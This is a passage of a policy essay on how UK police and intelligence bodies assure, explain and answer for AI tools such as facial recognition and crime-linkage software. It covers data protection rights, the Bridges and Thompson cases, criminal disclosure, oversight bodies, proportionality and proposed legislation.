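Testing can therefore replace explanations when choosing a tool, setting its threshold and deciding when to withdraw it. But a test result alone gives an officer nothing to check in the case she is deciding.

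### Assurance when a supplier built the system

Testing is also harder when the organisation that uses a system did not build it. A 2024 report on third-party AI by Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald, for CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, defines AI assurance as a set of processes that continue throughout a system's life. Karner and colleagues quote this definition in a later CETaS paper. Assurance covers more than accuracy. It should establish and communicate how far a system does everything it is meant to and nothing it should not, how far it fits the values of the organisation that uses it, and whether it is lawful and suitable for its setting.

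Suppose a supplier tells a police force that its crime-linkage tool puts a truly linked burglary in the top 20 for 90% of cases. The force should first ask where those cases came from and whether the tool was trained on them. It should then test the tool on solved burglaries from its own records that the supplier has never seen. If the tool succeeds in 45 of 50 cases, its success rate is also 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 78% to 97%.

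A lawyer and a senior officer would still need to decide whether the force may use the tool for this purpose. Somebody must record which version the force tested and repeat the test when the supplier changes the tool. The contract has to allow this, since suppliers may want to keep much of the detail confidential.

Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 people from government and industry in 2025 and found that practices varied widely. One organisation in the intelligence community does most of its assurance in-house and uses outside tools only for specialist tests. GCHQ has published Bailo, its software for storing models with *model cards*, which are standard documents about each model. Every card goes through separate technical and policy reviews.

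Interviewees said defence had "pockets of excellence" but that its assurance was immature overall, with too few specialists and limited secure computing. The Ministry of Defence has set up a Model Arena where suppliers test their models against each other on defence tasks. One interviewee wanted the government to set the standards, outside companies to test against them, and the government to validate the results. This would be sensible if the government kept enough experts to notice a poor test.

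Policing is further behind. Forces have no standard approach and differ in how much risk they will accept. They can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they return to the same few vetted companies. Interviewees worried that forces would become dependent on these companies. Assurance raises the same concern, because if a small group of firms builds, advises on and tests police systems, a force may struggle to find a tester with no interest in the result.

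The interviews are a useful guide to practice, but they don't show that assured systems make fewer mistakes. The paper also aims to help the assurance industry grow, and some of the interviewees sell assurance. Buyers should ask for the test results, because a buyer with only a certificate, like an analyst with only a score, can't see what it is based on.

### Explanations that lead to evidence

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, offers a way to decide which explanations deserve weight. Dykstra, who works for the defence contractor RTX BBN, writes about the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He starts from the fact that nobody fully understands a large software system. In his view people can still answer for their use of one if six conditions hold:

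- They have stated what their understanding covers and what it assumes.
- Someone can inspect the evidence for it.
- A particular person is responsible.
- The remaining unknowns are visible.
- People can act on what they know, for example by stopping the system.
- Someone keeps the understanding up to date as the system changes.

Like Relins and Birks, Dykstra warns that people may accept a plausible explanation in place of evidence. By his standard, an investigator should give little weight to the explanation "the tool flagged this student because of rapid transfers" until they can open the list of payments.

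This fits the experiments fairly well. Explanations helped people who were trying to spot deceptive writing, where they supplied information the readers lacked, as evidence often does. An organisation can also test this without measuring anybody's understanding. For example, an inspector could pick 50 explanations from last month and count how many lead to a record that supports them. Dykstra proposes a similar measure, which he calls evidence linkage, and another called invalidation latency, for how long people go on relying on a claim after its basis has failed.

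His argument is conceptual, and he has not shown that people who work this way catch more errors. Two objections also limit it. First, an explanation can be useful without leading to evidence about the case. The heatmap that helped Zocholl and colleagues investigate why a model mistook a banana for a handgun was evidence about the model, which developers need. An analyst also benefits from learning that a tool ignores the method of entry, even though this doesn't lead her to evidence of who committed the burglary.

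Second, evidence that people can inspect may still be a poor check on the system, as when facial recognition software picks out a lookalike for an officer to examine. An inspector who only counted linked records would miss this problem.

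## What courts and affected people can demand

An inspector can ask a police force for the records behind its explanations, but a suspect, a bank customer or someone stopped in the street must first find a legal basis for asking. No single UK law entitles people to an explanation of every AI output that affects them. They can make a request under data protection law, ask a court to review a force's policy, sue for damages or, if they are charged, use the rules on criminal disclosure.

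### Data protection requests

Banks come under the UK GDPR, the general data protection regime. Police forces and the National Crime Agency come under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 when they process data to fight crime, while MI5, MI6 and GCHQ come under Part 4. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions in all three regimes, and the changes took full effect on 5 February 2026.

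| | Police (Part 3) | Intelligence services (Part 4) |
|---|---|---|
| When a decision counts as automated | Nobody had "meaningful human involvement" in it | Nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it |
| Which decisions the rules cover | Those with a legal or similarly significant effect that is adverse | Those that significantly affect the person |
| What the person can get | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest it | Reconsideration, if the law authorised the automated decision |
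| Right to the reasoning | Not among the listed safeguards | Yes, on request, even if a person made the decision |

A force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as it reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as a face scan that identifies someone, the force can't automate it without legal authority or the person's explicit consent.

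Few police decisions reach this point. According to the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, which predates the changes, police rarely make adverse decisions by automated means alone. A ranked list of burglaries isn't a decision about a person, and an officer makes the decision to arrest someone. The safeguards therefore offer little help in the early stages of an investigation, where police use most of the tools that Taka and colleagues counted.

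Banks face much the same test. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* says the rules apply when a system makes a significant decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement. If a bank's software automatically closed a customer's account, the customer could ask for a person to review the decision. The customer could not use these rules to find out about a suspicious activity report, because the bank's reporting officer decides whether to send one and must not tip the customer off.

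Under section 98 of the Data Protection Act 2018, in Part 4 (*Intelligence services processing*), people can ask an intelligence service for "knowledge of the reasoning underlying the processing" if it processes their data and applies the results to them. The decision does not have to be automated or significant. On paper, people therefore have a clearer right to reasons from GCHQ than from their local police.

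Affected people will find this right hard to use in practice, because they have to suspect that a service has processed their data and the service can rely on the national security exemption. The section also doesn't specify how much detail an answer must contain. An answer could describe the system in general ("We look for unusual patterns of contact") or explain the output ("You rang three numbers that two suspects also rang").

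People can also ask the police for a copy of their personal data. Alvi Choudhury might get his similarity score and the photograph that the software matched, but the score would not explain why the software made the match, and the force could refuse to release anything that would harm an investigation.

### An officer who accepts everything

Suppose a police force uses a tool like HART to recommend who should get a place on a programme instead of being prosecuted. In one month, a custody officer accepts all 200 of its recommendations, spending four seconds on each. Refusing someone a place exposes them to prosecution, so it probably counts as a significant adverse decision.

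The question under Part 3 is whether her involvement was meaningful. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging it must consider how far the decision came from profiling, and this one came almost entirely from it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), which London's innovation office, LOTI, produced with the law firm Shoosmiths as guidance for public bodies, says that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. Under the ICO's police guidance, a reviewer should consider all the available input and output data. Nobody can read a custody record in four seconds, so a person refused a place would have a strong argument that the tool made the decision.

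Her speed alone doesn't show whether she made the decision. Four seconds may be enough if she had already read every record and written down her own view before the recommendation appeared. Another officer might spend ten minutes looking at a screen that shows only the word "high" and contribute nothing. A court would need to know what the officer could see, whether she had the authority to disagree, and what she recorded. A force that shows its officers how the model's trees voted, and keeps their notes, will find it easier to prove that the officers made the decisions.

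If an MI5 officer accepted 200 recommendations in the same way, however, her decisions would not count as automated. Under Part 4, it is enough that the process gave her an opportunity to reject the recommendations, even if she never used it. The 2025 Act also lets a minister place some joint work by the police and the intelligence services under Part 4, where this weaker test would apply to police officers too.

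The police test could also change, because the home secretary can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases. Regulations could require an officer to see the evidence behind a recommendation, or they could treat a click on "confirm" as enough.

### R (Bridges) v South Wales Police

On 21 December 2017, South Wales Police parked a van with facial recognition cameras on Queen Street, a shopping street in Cardiff. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, says he came within about ten feet of it before seeing any sign that the cameras were in use. He says the force also scanned his face at a defence exhibition the following March. He applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully, with support from the campaign group Liberty. He lost in 2019 and appealed.

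The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes a trial in which the force may have scanned 500,000 faces at about 50 deployments. Its watchlists included wanted and missing people, but also people "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes.

Bridges won on three of his five grounds. The judges held that the force's use of the cameras was not "in accordance with the law", because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy. They found that the force's assessment of the risks to people's data was deficient as a result. They rejected his arguments that the scanning was disproportionate and that the force's policy document on sensitive data was inadequate.

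His third successful ground was the *public sector equality duty*, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might affect different groups, including people of different races and sexes. Bridges complained that the force had never found out whether its software was biased.

The force had relied partly on a "human failsafe", which required two people, at least one of them a police officer, to agree before anyone acted on a match. The judges found this insufficient because people also make mistakes, especially when they identify strangers, and because the duty concerns what a force finds out before it adopts a policy.

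The force also had figures from one of its constables, who had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. About 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones concerned white north European people, so he saw no sign of bias. But he didn't know who had walked past without raising an alert, because the system deleted their data. About 205 of the false alerts were for white people and three were for others. If 200,000 white people and 1,000 others had passed the cameras, the false alert rates would have been about 0.1% and 0.3%. The constable's figures were therefore consistent with software that was three times as likely to wrongly flag someone who wasn't white.

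The supplier, NEC, refused to release details of its training data, calling them commercially sensitive. Its witness said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could tell from these assurances whether the software was biased. The judges accepted that NEC's position might be understandable, but held that the force could not delegate its equality duty. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through an independent check, that the software had no unacceptable bias.

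Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the judges had no evidence that it was. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the central question as how to divide the burden of testing and proof between the government and the person affected. The judgment sensibly puts the duty to investigate on the force, because a passer-by has no way to test a police camera. The force can still investigate if the supplier keeps its training data secret. That data can reveal why the software might be biased, but the force can measure the bias itself by running the software on faces whose identities it already knows. If the supplier prevents that test too, the force should buy different software.

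Bridges got a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, but no order stopping it from using the cameras and no explanation of how they had processed his face.

### Thompson and Carlo, and claims for damages

According to *AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, the courts did not discuss AI in public decision-making again for more than five years. The next case arose partly from the Metropolitan Police's stop of Shaun Thompson in February 2024. Facial recognition software had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. As in Choudhury's case, a technical explanation of the match would probably not have helped him, because it would have pointed to a real family likeness. He showed the officers several identity documents, but they still demanded his fingerprints, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*.

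Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the campaign group's director, argued that the force's policy gave officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court disagreed in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The September 2024 policy allows deployments only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be. It sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior approval. The court held that these constraints met the standard that South Wales Police had failed to meet in 2020.

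The judgment should not be read as approval of the software. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty. The judges refused to admit expert reports on how widely and how effectively the Met used the cameras, because these did not bear on whether the policy was lawful. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered, including whether the Met has done enough to check for bias, the point on which South Wales Police lost.

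Thompson said he would appeal. The case had already led the Met to accept that parts of its earlier policy were not "clearly expressed" and to remove some broad categories from its watchlists. This made the rules clearer for everyone but did not explain anything about Thompson's own stop.

A claim for damages is better suited to that. If someone sues for false imprisonment, the police have to justify the detention, and both sides must normally disclose the documents that help or harm their case. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that Choudhury's claim is against both Thames Valley Police and Hampshire Constabulary. He could ask for the list of candidates, the officers' notes and the messages between the two forces. These would show what the officers knew when they decided to arrest him, and so give him the justification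 he has been missing.

Few people will get that far. A claimant has to know that software was involved, pay for a lawyer or find one who will take the risk, and refuse to settle. The Met paid Thompson to settle his claim, so no judge in that claim ruled on whether the officers had good reason to keep him there.

### A lead and a piece of evidence

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove its case with evidence, but most AI outputs are only leads. A face match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this.

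If prosecutors don't use an AI output in court, they don't have to explain it to the jury. The defence can then learn about it only through disclosure. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, the prosecution must hand over any material that could reasonably undermine its case or help the defence, including material it doesn't plan to use. The police must keep relevant records and follow reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect.

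A list of suggested faces would often meet that test, particularly if the defendant ranked 32nd on it. The supplier's training data is harder to get, because the police may never have had it. The defence can ask the court to order the supplier to produce specific documents, but it must show that they are likely to matter as evidence. It can't ask for everything in the hope of finding a flaw.

Authorities cannot disclose records they never made. Big Brother Watch warned, in response to the inspectorate's report on retrospective searches, that police were not logging their searches, so people could become suspects with no record of why.

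If the prosecution wants the jury to rely on a score, it will usually need an expert witness, because jurors can't judge the method themselves. The expert's duty to the court comes before any duty to the side that pays her. She has to set out her method and reasons, and the judge can exclude her opinion if its basis isn't reliable enough. An expert on the burglary tool would have to tell the jury whether 0.82 was a calibrated probability and whether the test cases resembled these two burglaries. If the supplier won't let her examine or test the tool, she will have little to base her opinion on except the supplier's marketing claims.

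### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a party that wanted to use a computer record in a criminal trial first had to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body, and the burden moved to the person challenging the record.

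In the Post Office scandal, courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of theft and false accounting after Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, reported shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. The defendants had no means of examining Horizon, so they could not point to a fault in it, and the Post Office failed to disclose faults it knew about. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions in one judgment in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act to quash most of the rest.

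In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It focused mainly on evidence that software generates, as opposed to text messages or photographs that a device only stores. The presumption was still in force when the call closed that April.

Even a successful challenge to the presumption that computers work properly might not address the errors an AI system makes without malfunctioning. Horizon went wrong because of software faults, but a face matcher can run exactly as designed and still pick the wrong man, because its matches are only estimates. A jury told only that the computer was "working properly" could take this to mean that the match was right. A reformed rule would therefore need to require the error rate for cases like the one before the court, as well as proof that nothing had broken.

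Another rule, in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, is more useful to defendants. If a machine's statement depends on information a person supplied, the prosecution can't use it as evidence of a fact without proving that the information was accurate. The score from a police burglary tool depends on what officers typed, so if an officer recorded the method of entry wrongly, the defence could object to the score without knowing anything about the model.

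### From a ranked lead to a charge

Suppose a court convicted a man of burglary A last year. A crime-linkage tool now ranks an unsolved burglary, B, first among possible links to burglary A, with a score of 0.82. A detective gets a warrant to search the man's flat, officers find a watch stolen in burglary B, and prosecutors charge him.

| Stage | What the defence can learn | What it may not learn |
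|---|---|---|
| Search | What the warrant allows officers to look for, and the grounds for it if the court releases them | That "intelligence" meant a ranked list |
| Arrest and interview | Why the police suspect him, in outline, and any document essential to challenging his detention | The score and the other crimes on the list |
| First court hearing | A summary of the prosecution's case | Material that the prosecution won't use |
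| Preparation for trial | A schedule of unused material, and anything on it that could help him | How the supplier built the tool |
| After he sets out his defence | Further material relevant to that defence, by court order if necessary | Anything that nobody recorded |

The tool matters most when the detective applies for a warrant, which is also when the defence knows least. The man isn't there to object, so she must tell the magistrate about anything that weakens her case. If she says there is an 82% chance that the same person committed both burglaries, and nobody has calibrated the score, she has misled the magistrate. The man's solicitor might discover this months later and ask a court to quash the warrant.

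Showing that a search was unlawful might not help the defendant at trial. A judge can exclude evidence that would make the proceedings unfair, but doesn't have to exclude a stolen watch just because the police found it in an unlawful search.

The defence may do better by using the tool to look for another suspect. The man says he bought the watch at a market. The police searched for crimes similar to burglary A, so his lawyer asks which crimes are most similar to burglary B. If the police have already run that search and burglary C ranks above burglary A, the prosecutor should disclose the result, especially if the man who committed burglary C has a stall at the market. If they haven't run it, the defence lawyer can argue that the search is a reasonable line of inquiry. She needs the list of similar crimes for this, but not a chart of feature contributions.

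A defendant who pleads guilty at the first hearing will probably never see the schedule of unused material, and may serve the sentence without learning that software was involved in the case.

### The right to know and the official reply

A person can use any of these routes only if they know, or can find out, that the police used an AI system. Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022), in *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*, found that even researchers struggled to learn which tools UK criminal justice bodies had, who used them and for what. The information they found was often too limited to evaluate a tool.

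Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* makes eight demands of the government. One is that the police tell anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision and give them enough information to understand and challenge it. This would go well beyond the existing safeguards in Part 3, because it would cover decisions officers make with an AI system's help. Liberty also wants a named person to answer for each decision, and a ban on any system that doesn't leave a clear, traceable record of how decisions were reached.

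The police reply that the technology is accurate and that people check its results. Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, says in Eastern Eye's *London police win court battle over live facial recognition* that the force's live cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year and raised 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Policing minister Sarah Jones adds that law-abiding people "have nothing to fear".

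Twelve false alerts is a very good result, but arrests are a poor measure of the harm, since officers didn't arrest Thompson either. Rowley's figures also cover only live cameras, whereas a retrospective search led to Choudhury's arrest. If errors are this rare, explaining each one to the person affected would take the police very little work.

The government accepts that the law needs to change. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* says the watchdog will be able to pause deployments and forces will have to show independent evidence that their software isn't biased. Alex Murray of Police.AI welcomed the plan as a clearer framework for forces.

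These proposals would meet much of Liberty's demand for testing and a regulator. They would help individuals less, since a watchdog could pause a camera deployment without telling Choudhury why officers came to his door. They may also leave out some tools. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* describes a framework for biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies", which may not include a crime-linkage tool or a language model that summarises the contents of a suspect's phone.

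Police have good reasons not to tell everyone immediately. A suspect who learns that software has linked him to a burglary may get rid of the watch, and a force can't write to everyone whose record it searches. But once Thames Valley Police had released Choudhury and accepted that he wasn't the burglar, telling him about the match would have put nothing at risk in his own case. Parliament could require forces to notify people after an arrest or a search, as soon as doing so would no longer harm an investigation. The notice would include the output, the checks that officers made and the name of someone who can answer questions about them.

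## What supervisors, inspectors and oversight bodies demand

Naming an officer in a notice achieves little unless someone can make that officer answer for the decision and can act on the answer. *Accountability* is a relation with four parts: who must answer, who can demand the answer, which decision it concerns, and what consequences follow.

### Explaining an output and answering for a decision

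Suppose an analyst uses a crime-linkage tool to find a link between two burglaries. She tells the senior investigator which details produced the score and warns him that one record is missing the method of entry. He merges the inquiries anyway, and detectives lose three months before finding that the link is wrong.

The analyst can explain the output, but she can't answer for the decision to merge the inquiries, because she had no authority to make it. The investigator has to answer for it, even if he doesn't know how the tool works, because he could have waited.

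| Who answers | To whom | For what | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Her supervisor | Reporting the link and its limits accurately | Retraining, or misconduct proceedings if she hid the blank |
| Senior investigator | Chief officers, and perhaps a court | Merging the inquiries | Someone else takes over the case |
| Officer who approved the tool | The chief constable and regulators | Letting analysts use it on the evidence available | The force withdraws it |
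| Supplier | The force | Delivering what the contract promised | Loss of the contract |

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, a literature review, Blanchard and Taddeo (2023) treat explainability and accountability as one set of challenges. The two are connected, since an investigator would find it harder to defend his decision if an analyst had given him only a score. But a force can have either without the other, by holding an officer responsible for relying on a tool that nobody could explain, or by owning an explainable tool for which nobody is responsible.

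### Records and rules inside an organisation

Supervisors need a record made at the time. A useful entry in the investigator's decision log might read:

"At 10.20 on 14 May, I merged inquiries A and B. The tool ranked B first, with an uncalibrated score of 0.82. The analyst warned that the method of entry is blank for B. I relied mainly on similar shoe prints. I will separate the inquiries if the laboratory rules out a match."

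A supervisor who read "AI-assisted link, reviewed by an officer" couldn't tell whether the investigator had heard the warning, though that wording would be quicker to write.

Records also keep a force from crediting a tool with results it didn't produce. Biometric Update reports that Suffolk Constabulary recorded four arrests across three live facial recognition operations in August 2026, but two of the arrests came during a deployment in which the cameras raised no alerts. Anyone who saw only the total could attribute all four to the cameras. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from live facial recognition.

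The police chiefs' AI covenant of 2023 commits forces to using AI that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. It lists "explainable" and "accountable" separately, so a force can't meet the accountability commitment just by explaining an output. The chiefs' later AI playbook gives practical advice on applying these principles. Neither document is law, and a force that ignores the covenant faces no set penalty.

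The College of Policing's guidance on data-driven technology covers a tool from the first proposal to its evaluation in use. It is part of the College's authorised professional practice, which officers should follow unless they have a good reason not to. An officer who departs from it must therefore be able to explain why, and inspectors can compare a force's conduct with it.

Daragh Murray told the New Statesman that without a unifying legal framework, the safeguards promised for Police.AI amount to self-regulation. Self-regulation can still have consequences, as it did when Merseyside Police assessed the data protection risks of giving officers facial recognition to use on the street. The force found about 300,000 custody photographs overdue for deletion and has held back from using the technology because of them, according to Biometric Update. But the High Court ruled on unlawfully kept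 photographs in 2012, so forces have had 14 years to fix the problem themselves.

### What outside bodies can inspect

Three bodies do most of the outside inspection, and each has a different remit.

| Body | What it inspects | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Covert powers, such as interception, used by the police, intelligence agencies and others | Inspect records; refuse warrants through its judges | Supervise police AI that involves no covert powers |
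| Information Commissioner | Use of personal data, including by police and banks | Demand information, audit, order changes and fine | Decide whether an arrest was a good idea |
| Police inspectorate | How well forces work | Examine documents, interview staff, publish findings | Order a force to stop using a tool |

In March 2025, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) said its inspectors want to know whether AI increases the number of people public authorities can investigate, and whether it changes the intrusion on suspects and bystanders (IPCO, 2025). Both questions are about a tool's effects, so an agency could not answer them just by explaining each output.

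In June 2025 the ICO announced a plan to audit police facial recognition, according to Police Professional's *ICO unveils plans to support responsible AI innovation*. In August 2026 it published audits of five forces, with 107 recommendations. It found that forces complied better when using live cameras than when running retrospective searches, and raised concerns that the software that searches the police national database may perform differently across demographic groups. It also wanted forces to check that they were allowed to use the photographs they searched. Home Office ministers plan to offer forces a replacement algorithm in 2027. They say independent testers found it highly accurate and free of bias.

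An Information Commission run by a board is to replace the ICO under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, resigned in June 2026, and his deputy, Paul Arnold, temporarily took over his responsibilities, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*. The forces may therefore have to show new leaders that they have carried out the 107 recommendations.

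The police inspectorate traced a non-existent football match cited by West Midlands Police to Copilot, but its inspectors knew where to look only because of a public controversy. It would be much harder for them to find a Copilot answer that an officer had put in an ordinary burglary file without checking it.

William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, has the most relevant title but little power. He does not control whether or how police use facial recognition, and he only advises on the code of practice, which belongs to the home secretary.

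### When a machine examines the data

Oversight of covert powers depends heavily on *proportionality*, which means that an intrusion on privacy must be justified by what it achieves. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, set out the four questions that UK courts use:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
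2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the person's rights and the community's interests?

The CETaS report draws on interviews and focus groups with 14 people, mostly from government and law enforcement. Some used "necessary" to mean that the aim was important, and others to mean that nothing less intrusive would work. An agency could therefore call an AI search "necessary" because terrorism is serious, without showing that less intrusive methods would fail.

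The participants also disagreed about whether a machine intrudes less than a person. One government lawyer thought it mattered that software can discard a message before anyone becomes aware of it. The opposing view was that collecting, storing and processing the message is an intrusion whether a person or a machine does it. A police lawyer suggested, as a starting point, that software shouldn't do a search that a person wouldn't be allowed to do.

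That is a sensible first test, but it leaves out scale. An officer can read 500 emails from one suspect, or 500 that software has selected from the emails of two million people. In the second case, all two million have had their emails searched, and the software may have stored a guess about each of them. Whether those guesses are kept and what other systems can use them for probably matter more than whether anyone reads the emails.

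In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal found that the cameras had a negligible effect on the privacy of a passer-by in Edward Bridges' position, and that this effect didn't carry more weight because other people experienced it too. Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary scanned 406,001 faces over the past year and recorded 26 arrests, or one for about every 15,600 faces. Big Brother Watch called this "completely disproportionate", but under Bridges a passer-by could not win a case by adding up the effects on everyone else scanned.

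Janjeva and colleagues cite critics who think this overlooks the main problem, which is that such a system puts a whole population under surveillance. They also note that the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 singles out large personal datasets for particular consideration because most of the people in them are of no interest. A regulator can consider the combined effect on everyone, even where a court has to decide one person's claim.

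Most of the lawyers were wary of measuring intrusion with a number, although it would make comparisons easier. Nobody can say what separates a 30% infringement of privacy from a 31% infringement, and a precise figure could give false confidence in the borderline cases that need the most thought. Janjeva and colleagues instead propose questions under six headings: datasets, results (which includes explainability), human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources.

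The report also notes that approving AI tools case by case can miss the risk of combining them. One tool might transcribe calls, a second pick out the names mentioned, and a third rank those names for further surveillance. Each step may look modest when a different manager approves it, so the report recommends that agencies map how their systems feed into each other.

The framework hasn't been shown to produce better decisions. In a study that Janjeva and colleagues cite, legal experts' policy preferences appeared to affect what they judged proportionate. Fixed questions may not change those preferences, but they make it easier to see where two people disagree.

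The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, builds on the CETaS report's framework and arranges its questions by stage of a model's life, from the first idea to the use of its results. Muffy Calder chaired the panel and co-wrote the CETaS report, so the aid is not an independent endorsement of the framework. It is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test, and the panel's advice can't bind the judges who decide on warrants.

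### A warrant application that depends on an AI tool

Suppose MI5 suspects four people of planning an attack and wants to intercept their phone calls for three months. The most intrusive powers need approval from both a minister and an independent judge (a Judicial Commissioner), as the impact assessment for the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* explains. The investigators expect about 10,000 calls, too many to listen to in time, so they want to use a tool that transcribes every call and flags those that may concern the plot.

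They have tested it on an invented earlier case in which officers listened to all 10,000 calls and found 50 that mattered.

| Method | Calls officers hear | Relevant calls found | Irrelevant calls heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers listen to everything | 10,000 | 50 | 9,950 |
| Tool with a high threshold | 600 | 45 | 555 |
| Tool with a low threshold | 1,500 | 49 | 1,451 |

A poor application might say, "AI will reduce intrusion by 94%." With the high threshold, officers would hear 94% fewer calls, but the tool would still transcribe all 10,000, including calls to doctors and children. The claim also omits the five relevant calls the tool would miss.

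A better one might say:

"The tool will transcribe every call on the four phones. In a test on an earlier case, it flagged 1,500 of 10,000 calls and found 49 of the 50 that mattered. A keyword search found only 20, because the suspects used code words. Those suspects spoke English, but two of the present suspects often speak Kurdish. We have not tested the tool on Kurdish, so Kurdish-speaking officers will listen to calls in Kurdish. We will delete transcripts of unflagged calls after 30 days. An officer will listen to any flagged call before it leads to surveillance of anyone new."

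This answers several of the panel's questions: why simpler software would not be enough, whether the test data resemble the real data, whether people can review the results, and whether one system's output will lead to more collection. The commissioner would learn less from a chart of the words that produced each flag.

The commissioner can also question the threshold. The lower one finds four more relevant calls, but officers must listen to 896 more irrelevant ones. That is probably justified if the attack may be days away, but perhaps not in a two-year inquiry into fundraising. The 30-day limit involves a similar choice, since deleting the transcripts protects the suspects' families but removes any chance of finding a missed call later.

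A Judicial Commissioner reviews the minister's decision using the principles a court would apply in judicial review. A commissioner who refuses to approve it must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide.

Approval doesn't end the agency's responsibility. In a 2023 case about MI5's data handling, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert powers, warned that if the deletion process later failed, MI5 couldn't excuse the breach by having marked it internally as a "high legal risk".

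### Public records of tools

Warrant applications are secret, but some public bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a common form for these records, covering what a tool does, why the organisation uses it, what data it needs, how people are involved and what the risks are.

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments have to complete a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with the public directly. They can withhold information for reasons such as national security. Police forces may use the standard but don't have to, and it doesn't cover the intelligence agencies. The same tool could therefore appear in the records if the Home Office ran it but not if a local force did.

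The Police.AI registry could close part of that gap. It is meant to tell people about their local force's use of AI, according to techUK's *New national AI policing centre set to help forces benefit from technology*. Computer Weekly reported in January 2026 that it would also set out the steps taken to check that each tool was reliable before officers used it. The registry had not yet launched when the centre opened that June, and the best public list was probably still the one by Taka and colleagues.

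Its usefulness will depend on the entries. A resident would learn almost nothing from "tested and approved". An entry for a crime-linkage tool should give the version, the date of the last test, the force whose records the testers used, how often a true link reached the top 20, and the officer responsible. A defence lawyer could then see whether the force had tested the tool on cases like her client's, though she would still need disclosure to find out what the tool produced in that case.

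### The planned law on facial recognition

The government said in July 2025 that it would write a specific legal framework for police facial recognition. Its consultation ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 13,845 submissions. Many respondents wanted police to use the technology only in exceptional cases, where less intrusive methods wouldn't work, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*.

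In May 2026, the King's Speech placed the framework in a Police Reform Bill, but the details were still unsettled by July. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* describes a hearing at which Lord Foster, who chairs the Lords' Justice and Home Affairs Committee, asked Shabana Mahmood why the framework was taking so long and why she had let forces move from mobile to fixed cameras in the meantime. She replied that the technology already had a legal basis, but wider use across 43 forces needed a robust framework. About 18 forces were using live facial recognition in some form.

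The plan published in November would require police to justify a deployment against set criteria, including the seriousness of the crime, the scale of the deployment and its effect on people's rights. The government also plans consistent rules, where appropriate, for private users such as shops, with a separate code of practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, wants that code to be mandatory, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*.

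Twelve rights groups, in a statement reported in Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, ask that before each live deployment of the cameras, a judge or independent authority approve it and police show that the person they want is likely to be there. Webster takes a middle position in Biometric Update's *Set and enforce clear lines for police biometrics, UK Commissioner tells policymakers*, calling for an independent regulator to authorise high-risk uses in advance and to audit and inspect the rest.

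Under the plans, the new regulator could pause deployments, which Webster can't do now, but by then people would already have had their faces scanned. Prior approval would prevent some bad deployments but delay urgent ones, so the rights groups allow for emergencies with extra paperwork.

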